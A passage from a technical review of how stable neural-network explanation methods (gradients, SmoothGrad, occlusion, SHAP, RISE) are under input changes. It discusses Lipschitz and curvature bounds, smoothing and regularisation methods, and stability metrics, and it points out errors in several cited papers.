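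Ghorbani and colleagues had already suggested penalising the spectral norms of the weights to protect explanations. They proposed that the Lipschitz constant of the gradient is at most the product, over all layers, of ‖W‖² times the Lipschitz constant of φ′. Their derivation wrongly assumes that the Lipschitz constant of a product of two functions is the product of their Lipschitz constants. For example, the function x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but x² has no finite Lipschitz constant.

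The formula fails for most ordinary networks. If the last layer is linear, its φ′ is constant and has a Lipschitz constant of 0, which makes the whole product 0. The formula would then imply that the gradient is the same everywhere, however nonlinear the earlier layers are. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the calculation as "suggestive rather than conclusive", and their practical suggestion still holds because the correct bound also falls when the norms do.

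Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that having many inputs makes explanations fragile. For a model g(w·x) with a single nonlinear unit, changing each input by a small amount t in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by t times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and 784 equal weights, that is 28t, which can change the slope of g considerably. However, the gradient of this model is always a multiple of w, so only its length changes, and Ghorbani and colleagues remove that difference by rescaling each map so that its entries add up to 1. A model therefore needs at least two units for its map to change.

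### Curvature at a constant score

A general bound on the Hessian covers every direction, but an attacker who wants to leave the score alone can move in only some of them. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore studied, in their 2019 paper, the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction turns as fast as the surface bends. If n(x) is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and p and q are nearby inputs on the surface, then for a softplus network

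‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC × d(p, q),

where d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. C is a sum of products of layer norms, like the one above, divided by the smallest length of the gradient in that neighbourhood. Shrinking the last layer reduces the numerator and the denominator equally, so it does not improve this bound.

The distance between two points along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. Two images can therefore look almost identical and still have very different explanation maps, even if the surface bends gently everywhere between them. For ReLU networks β is infinite, so the bound is useless. In 2020 the group derived a separate bound for these networks, which depends on the layers' Frobenius norms and on the number of kinks on the path between the two inputs.

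### Smoothing only the explanation

The theorem suggests a remedy that requires no retraining. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions but replace ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation. A β of around 1 worked well. Lowering β made the maps of manipulated images resemble the original maps again for all six methods.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this and found that the manipulated maps matched their targets less closely than without smoothing, while the perturbations were about as visible or slightly more visible. The smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 of each.

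However, the smoothed map describes a different function from the one that makes the prediction. At x = 0.1, the slope of |x| is 1, but the softplus version with β = 1 has a slope of only 0.05. In a real network, DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start β at 30 instead of 10 in their attacks because the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map at smaller values. A smoothed map may fairly summarise the network's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood, but its stability alone does not show this.

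### Training smoother networks

Changing the network itself avoids this mismatch. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, softplus activations, and a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian at the training images.

Computing the full Hessian H would take one backward pass per input pixel, so its Frobenius norm is estimated instead. If v is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Hv‖² over draws of v equals the squared Frobenius norm of H. A single random v therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm, and computing Hv takes only one extra backward pass through the gradient calculation.

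To test the networks, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. A correlation of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern. These networks had no Hessian penalty:

| Activation | Weight decay | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 85.75 | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 88.63 | 0.45 |
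| ReLU | 0.005 | 86.10 | 0.62 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 81.41 | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 88.84 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | 86.80 | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.005 | 86.13 | 0.64 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Increasing the weight decay to 0.005 or lowering β to 1 stabilised the maps further but reduced accuracy by about two points. Weight decay helped ReLU networks almost as much as softplus networks, although no finite curvature bound applies to ReLU networks. Smaller weights reduce the jumps in the gradient but don't remove them.

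The size of the Hessian does not predict the correlation well. Its average norm was 28.5 and 9.5 in the last two rows of the table, but the maps were about equally stable. This is probably because strong weight decay also shrinks the gradient, and a correlation ignores the overall size of a map. Stability depends on the curvature relative to the gradient.

Adding the Hessian penalty raised the correlation to 0.73, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and β = 10. The same network also gave more stable maps with other attribution methods. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation. A penalty that was too strong reduced accuracy.

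These experiments used random noise, while the theory concerns the worst-case perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues found that designed perturbations change maps much more than random ones do, so the correlations probably overstate how stable the maps would be under attack.

Wang and colleagues did test their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, against attacks. It penalises the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the training loss. The scores of a ReLU network have no curvature between kinks, but the loss does, because it includes a softmax. The approximation is

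Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the scores and p is the vector of class probabilities. The matrix in the middle has a spectral norm of at most ½, so the penalised eigenvalue is at most ‖J‖²/2. The penalty is therefore closely related to the Jacobian penalty of Roth and colleagues. It leaves out the kinks, so it limits how the gradient changes inside one linear piece but not how often or how far it jumps between pieces.

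Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels per pixel value. Their method made the maps more stable than ordinary training on nearly every measure, and did about as well as adversarial training. A competing method that directly penalises changes in integrated gradients gave the most stable maps, but it reduced accuracy and took much longer to train.

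### Low-curvature networks

The methods of Dombrowski and of Wang penalise the Hessian only at the training images or rely on general weight decay. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, instead train a network so that a bound on its relative curvature is small at every input. They define normalised curvature as

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + a small constant),

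where f is the loss. Multiplying f by any number leaves this ratio almost unchanged, so a network cannot lower it just by scaling down its outputs.

For a chain of two one-dimensional functions, f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) × f₁′.

Each function adds its own normalised curvature, multiplied by the slope of the functions before it. To keep the total small, training has to limit both the curvature of the activations and the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The paper's general formula also multiplies each term by the function's own slope, presumably by mistake. With that extra factor, the result for a single softplus would be at most β/4, but the true ratio approaches β for very negative inputs.

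Srinivas and colleagues use three components:

- A centred softplus, ln((1 + e^(βx))/2)/β, in which each β is learned. Ordinary softplus outputs ln 2/β at zero, which grows without limit as β shrinks. The centred version outputs 0 there, and approaches the straight line x/2.
- Spectral normalisation of every linear layer, with the norm of the convolution itself instead of the reshaped matrix.
- Batch normalisation with a learned upper limit, γ, on its Lipschitz constant. Fixing this limit at 1 made training fail.

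The training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the βs and the sum of the logarithms of the γs. Since the penalty depends only on these few numbers, it needs no second derivatives.

The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100. The middle columns of the table are averages over test images, and the last column gives accuracy under an iterative attack with perturbations of length 0.1. The gradient penalty penalises the length of the loss gradient at the training images, while CURE penalises the curvature of the loss there.

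| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4 | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0 |
| Low-curvature | 77.3 | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2 | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1 |
| Low-curvature with gradient penalty | 77.3 | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4 |
| CURE | 76.5 | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3 |
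| Adversarial training | 77.0 | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7 |

The low-curvature network had about a quarter of the standard network's normalised curvature, with almost no loss of accuracy. But its gradients were slightly longer, and its predictions were hardly more robust. This is the reverse of the sine example, where the slope is small but changes quickly. A straight line with a slope of 100 has no curvature, so its explanation is stable, but small input changes still change its output a lot. Robust predictions and stable explanations need different limits, and the network trained with both penalties did well on both.

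The low-curvature method alone reached the same curvature as softplus with weight decay, which Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed, but took 60% longer to train. It had an advantage only when combined with the gradient penalty. The combination took about 350 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 100 for standard training and 500 for adversarial training.

To measure the stability of explanations, Srinivas and colleagues added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 and recorded how far the loss gradient moved, relative to its original length. Low-curvature networks reduced this change by about a factor of ten. They also prove that if C never exceeds some value c, a perturbation of length t changes the gradient by at most a fraction

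t·c·e^(tc)

of its length. If c were 25, the average for the best network, a perturbation of length 0.01 could change the gradient by at most about 32%. At length 0.1 the formula allows a change of about 30 times the gradient's original length, so it guarantees nothing useful. A real guarantee would also need the largest curvature at any input, not an average over test images. Like the 2020 experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, this test used random noise and not an attack on the explanation.

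### Gaps between features

A user often cares only about which features come out as most important, and for that the curvature has to be small compared with the gaps between the features' scores. The reasoning behind the certified radius applies here with the gradient in place of the class scores. If the gradient has a Lipschitz constant of K, a perturbation δ moves the gradient by at most K‖δ‖, and the difference between two of its entries by at most √2·K‖δ‖. If one feature leads another by g, their order cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

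g / (√2·K).

For example, with K = 25 and a gap of 0.5, the order is guaranteed to stay the same up to a distance of about 0.014. Neighbouring pixels often have nearly equal scores, so the order of all the pixels in an image is rarely guaranteed. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore introduces R2ET, a training method that widens the gaps between feature scores and penalises the norm of the Hessian.

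## How stable explanations are when the network's constant is small

A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast some explanations change as the input changes, but not how fast the network's gradients change. Occlusion, for example, scores a feature by how much the output changes when a fixed value replaces that feature. Each score is a difference between two outputs, so a bound on how fast the outputs change also bounds how fast the scores change. Averaging gradients over random noise added to the input also makes them stable. Evidence on the stability of plain gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks comes only from measurements, and the results depend on how researchers define stability.

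### Measuring the stability of an explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, treat the explanation as a function of the input and estimate its local Lipschitz constant. If e(x) is the vector of attributions for an input x, their measure is the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ in a small neighbourhood of x. They chose a local constant because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs. For categorical data, where tiny changes make little sense, they compare x only with nearby examples in the test set.

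A black-box search for the worst x′ was limited to 200 evaluations, or 40 for the slowest methods. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, it found an almost identical image with a very different gradient map. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other.

Such a short search can miss the worst case, so the estimate may be too low. The ratio also depends on the scale of the explanation. Dividing a classifier's scores by 1,000 also divides the gradient's ratio by 1,000, although the map's pattern stays the same. If the explanation jumps, the ratio depends mostly on how close the jump is. The gradient of |x| jumps by 2 at zero, so with a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 the ratio is about 40 at x = 0.05, about 2,000 at x = 0.001, and zero at x = 0.2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal and use the measure only to compare methods.

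Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, object that this measure ignores what happens inside the network. A network can give two similar inputs the same label for different reasons, and then the explanation should change. They propose three scores, all of which start from the percentage change in each attribution but divide its norm by different things:

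| Score | Divides by |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input features |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | Change in the scores before the softmax |

Each score is the largest ratio over a set of perturbed inputs with the same predicted class, so a higher score means a less stable explanation. A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.

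Using percentages removes the effect of the explanation's scale but exaggerates changes in attributions close to zero. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, although the feature is still unimportant. The output score also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, because its denominator is not a percentage. Dividing those scores by 1,000 leaves the percentage changes in the gradient the same but makes the output score up to 1,000 times larger, whereas the 2018 measure gets smaller. If the output barely changes, the result depends on the minimum chosen for the denominator.

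Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on three tabular datasets, with 50 random perturbations for each of 100 test points. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation and output scores, by 12.7% on average. Because the perturbations were random, these results do not show how stable the methods are in the worst case.

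### Why occlusion inherits the network's stability

The occlusion score of feature i is

φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎),

where x₍ᵢ₎ is x with a fixed baseline value in place of feature i. When the input moves from x to x′, the first term changes by at most L‖x − x′‖. The second term obeys the same limit, because giving both inputs the same value for feature i can't move them further apart. Therefore

|φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)| ≤ 2L‖x − x′‖.

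A function can reach this limit if it rises with some other feature when feature i is present and falls equally fast when feature i is absent.

In the previous section, the gradient of f(x) = ε sin(x/ε) reversed over a tiny distance. With a baseline of 0, the function's occlusion score is f(x), which never exceeds ε.

For d features, the whole vector of occlusion scores can change by up to 2√d·L times the size of the input change, or 56L times for a 784-pixel image. The ranking is more stable because all the scores contain the same term f(x), which cancels when we subtract one score from another. The difference between two scores therefore changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. If one feature's score exceeds another's by g, a perturbation shorter than g/(2L) cannot change their order.

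As with the certified radius, a small L helps only if the gaps between scores are not also small. In a 1-Lipschitz network with pixel values from 0 to 1, replacing one pixel can change the output by at most 1. The 784 scores therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is at most 0.0026. A gap of that size guarantees the order of two scores only for input changes of up to 0.0013. Replacing whole patches instead of single pixels can produce larger gaps.

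*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) draws the same contrast for a wider class of methods. Attributions that work by removing features are stable if the network is Lipschitz, while gradient attributions require the network's gradient to be Lipschitz. Weight decay can help with both because it shrinks the Frobenius norms of the weights, which bound both constants.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the opposite in their experiments, where methods that perturb the input were less stable than gradient methods. This does not contradict the bound, because none of their networks had a controlled Lipschitz constant, and their tests on tabular data explained random forests, whose outputs change in jumps and so have no finite constant. Two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, also typically rely on random sampling, which can change the explanation even when the input stays the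 same.

### SmoothGrad and the overlap of two Gaussians

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on x, with standard deviation s in every direction. Its exact value is

G(x) = the average of ∇f(a) over a drawn from N(x, s²I).

Moving x by a short distance moves the Gaussian, but the old and new distributions mostly overlap. The overlap limits how far G can move:

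1. Let t be the distance between x and x′. The share of each Gaussian that lies outside the overlap is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −t/(2s) and t/(2s). Call this share q.
2. The overlap contributes the same amount to both averages, so it cancels when we subtract them.
3. No gradient is longer than L, so the remaining part of each Gaussian contributes a vector of length at most qL. The averages therefore differ by at most 2qL.
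4. The standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), and the interval in step 1 has length t/s, so q is at most t/(s√(2π)).

Together these steps give

‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (L/s) · ‖x − x′‖.

With L = 1, s = 0.1 and an input change of 0.01, the Gaussians share 96% of their mass, and the average gradient changes by at most 0.08. The plain gradient could change by as much as 2 over the same distance. The bound requires no assumption about curvature, so it also holds for ReLU networks. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) obtains the same factor of √(2/π) for randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over Gaussian noise.

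Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, state a smaller constant, L/(2s), but it fails for |x|, whose SmoothGrad value has a slope of √(2/π)/s, or about 0.80/s, at zero. Their theorem allows only 0.50/s. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which would give L/s, so they probably lost a factor of 2. They also show that SmoothGrad has the same expected value as a simplified version of LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs at the noisy inputs, so the corrected bound also covers that method.

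Wang and colleagues, who proposed Smooth Surface Regularization, prove another bound that does not involve L. If the output always lies between −F and F, G has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2F/s². For a class probability with s = 0.1, this bound is 200. The bound based on L is smaller only if L is below about 25, so for most ordinary networks SmoothGrad's stability comes from the noise and the limited range of the output.

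More noise makes the map more stable but less faithful to the network's behaviour at x. With s = 1, SmoothGrad gives |x| a slope of 0.08 at x = 0.1, where the true slope is 1. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. The paper also gives a bound, also proportional to 1/s, on how fast the map changes with the network's weights.

The guarantees apply to the exact average, but software averages a limited number of samples. For |x| at zero, each sampled gradient is 1 or −1, so the average of 50 samples has a standard deviation of 0.14, and two runs typically differ by about 0.2. With s = 1, moving x by 0.001 changes the exact average by 0.0008, so sampling error would hide the change. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given error grows with the square of L divided by that error.

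In experiments on small networks with 2 to 15 inputs, SmoothGrad's explanations of neighbouring points became very similar with about 200 samples. With less noise, the explanations became stable with fewer samples, although the theorem allows them to change faster in that case. This is probably because gradients vary less within a smaller neighbourhood, which reduces sampling error.

### SHAP, RISE and CXPlain

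Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the worst case with a probability. They call a network probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if, for two random data points within a distance r of each other,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds with a probability of at least 1 − α. The matching property of an explanation is its astuteness, which is the probability that the explanations of two such points differ by at most λ times the distance between them. Their theorems derive λ from L for three methods:

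- SHAP adds a feature to every possible subset of the others and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in output. Each change can move by at most 2L times the input change, and so can their average. For all d features together, λ is 2√d·L.
- CXPlain estimates how much the prediction changes when one feature is missing. Its λ is also 2√d·L.
- RISE averages the output over random masks that keep the feature. Each term contains one output instead of a difference between two, so λ is √d·L.

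The RISE theorem requires the Lipschitz condition to hold with certainty. Khan and colleagues also claim probabilistic versions of their theorems for CXPlain and SHAP, but these have a gap because, like RISE, both methods evaluate the network on inputs with missing features, which may look nothing like the data. Suppose every data point has two features between 1 and 2, and the network is constant there but changes steeply when one feature is 0. The network satisfies the probabilistic condition for any positive L, yet replacing a feature with 0 gives attributions that vary steeply. Khan and colleagues say that their CXPlain theorem needs no further assumption, and that their SHAP theorem works best when data points with missing features are rare. However, if such points are rare, a probabilistic condition over the data barely constrains the network's behaviour on them. A Lipschitz constant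 that covers every input avoids this problem.

They also trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its layers' Lipschitz constants. With the strong limit, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ for all three methods, as the theorems predict. This doesn't show that the rankings became more stable, because shrinking a network's outputs brings its attributions closer together even if their order is no more stable, as with the saliency maps in the previous section.

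To compare the predicted lower bounds with measured astuteness, Khan and colleagues set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as close. Measured astuteness was above the predicted bound in every case, often by a wide margin. The bounds are too loose to predict which method is most stable, since RISE has the smallest theoretical λ of the three but was the least astute in their comparison of methods.

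### Attributions on 1-Lipschitz networks

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ordinary ones, varying the training data instead of the input. They divided the data into five parts and trained five networks, leaving a different part out of each one's training data. For each image, they compared the explanation from the network that had not trained on it with those from the networks that had. They measured the distance between two explanations as 1 minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation, which compares how the explanations rank the pixels.

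Two scores summarise the distances between explanations. The generalisability score, MeGe, is 1/(1 + the average distance) over pairs of networks that both classify the image correctly. The consistency score, ReCo, measures how well the distance separates these pairs from pairs in which one network is wrong. It is 1 if explanations are always closer when both networks are right, and 0 if the distances don't separate the two groups at all.

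The table gives the consistency scores on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ build a coarse map from the activations of a late convolutional layer, weighted using gradients.

| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
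| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The generalisability score also improved for every method except Grad-CAM++. These gains are large, but the scores measure agreement between separately trained networks rather than how a map responds to a small change in the image. All the networks were about 78% accurate, which makes the comparison fairer, but the ResNet-18s fell below the 93% that Chiron and colleagues reached with the same architecture.

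Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, measured how stable explanations are for neighbouring inputs. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another with the shortest average distance. With two classes, the loss pushes the classes' average scores apart and penalises images whose margin is too small. Because the score can't change faster than the image, the gap between the averages can't exceed the average distance needed to move one class's images onto the other's.

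This loss gives the gradient a geometric meaning. For the function that minimises the loss exactly, the gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart, the point

x − f(x)∇f(x)

lies on the decision boundary and is the nearest adversarial example. The gradient then shows which pixels to change, and in which direction, to switch the class. A trained network only approximates this function.

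The table compares the gradient maps of these networks with those of unconstrained ones. Instability is 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the maps of neighbouring inputs. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a group of pixels and the drop in the score when random noise replaces those pixels.

| Dataset | Instability, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, unconstrained | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, unconstrained |
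|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.156 | −0.001 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.244 | 0.052 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.240 | 0.004 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better on both measures for every dataset, but their maps were still far from stable. The correlation between neighbouring maps was 0.40 to 0.49, compared with 0.09 to 0.31 for the unconstrained networks. The 1-Lipschitz maps also matched the regions that people consider important better than those of more than 100 other networks. On ImageNet, the constraint reduced accuracy from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many parameters, and training took three to six times as long.

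Serrurier and colleagues also argue that their networks make SmoothGrad unnecessary, because SmoothGrad's maps are nearly the same as the plain gradient maps. The evidence is strong for CelebA, where the distance between the two maps was 0.0003, compared with 0.14 for the unconstrained network. It is weaker for Cat vs Dog and ImageNet, where the distance was only 10% to 14% smaller than for the unconstrained networks.

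No theorem guarantees that these gradients are stable. The networks use the MinMax activation, which is piecewise linear, so their gradients can still jump. Even the ideal function's gradient jumps, because an image equally far from two parts of the decision boundary has two nearest adversarial examples, and the gradient switches direction as the image moves past this point. The improvement may also be due partly to the loss, the activation or the lack of batch normalisation, since the unconstrained networks differed in all three.

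### A reliability score that assumes too much

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, published a set of scores in February 2026 called the Explanation Reliability Index. Each score has the form

1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average change in the explanation under some small, ordinary change. The change may be noise in the input, a duplicated feature, a later version of the model or the next step in a time series. An average over random noise can hide rare but large changes, so a high score doesn't rule out an attack.

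The theorem assumes that the explanation is a function of the network's output, with a Lipschitz constant of L_E, so two inputs with the same output always have the same explanation. Under this assumption, Δ is at most L_E·L_f·ε for noise of average length at most ε, where L_f is the network's local Lipschitz constant. The theorem doesn't show that a small L_f is enough to stabilise explanations that depend on the input in other ways.

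Gradients do not meet this assumption. For example, |x| has the same output at 1 and −1, but its slopes there are 1 and −1. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues also violate the assumption in practice, because they replaced the whole map while keeping the output almost constant. Occlusion violates it even for the sum x₁ + x₂. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, but with a baseline of 0 their occlusion scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An explanation that satisfies the assumption must be the same for both inputs, so the theorem does not apply to gradients or occlusion, which it is meant to cover.

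A valid bound needs a separate argument for each method, like those for occlusion and SmoothGrad above.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the measured scores. The results include a change of −0.2885 for SHAP, although Δ is an average of distances and can't be negative. Random explanations changed less over time than integrated gradients did on all three datasets compared, so they score better for reliability over time.

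### Stable explanations that say nothing

An explanation that gives every input the same attributions is perfectly stable. It scores 0, the best possible result, on the 2018 measure and all three relative measures, and 1 on the reliability index and MeGe. Of the scores described here, only ReCo penalises it, because the distances between its explanations are the same whether the networks are right or wrong.

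Sengupta and colleagues tested this case. To measure usefulness, they trained a linear model on the features each explanation ranked highest and calculated how much of the variation in the target it explained. The constant explanation had a perfect score for stability over time, but its features explained none of the variation. The features ranked highest by the gradient multiplied by the input explained 87% of it, despite a stability score of only 0.21. The researchers conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their test casts doubt on whether it is necessary, since the most useful explanation was also the least stable over time.

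A faithful explanation sometimes has to be unstable. If a network computes |x|, its slope is −1 at x = −0.001 and 1 at x = 0.001, so an explanation that gives the same slope at both points is wrong for at least one of them.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. The fidelity score that Serrurier and colleagues used depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. For integrated gradients on their Fashion-MNIST network, the score was −0.005 when the replacement was random noise and 0.543 when it was zeros. Fel and colleagues found that a similar score hardly changed when they damaged a network's weights or trained it on wrong labels. An explanation can accurately describe a bad network, so a high fidelity score does not mean the network uses sensible features.

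How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a network may want to see every influence on its output, including background noise that matters for one image but not the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the data needs the features the network uses consistently, and may want an explanation more stable than the network itself.
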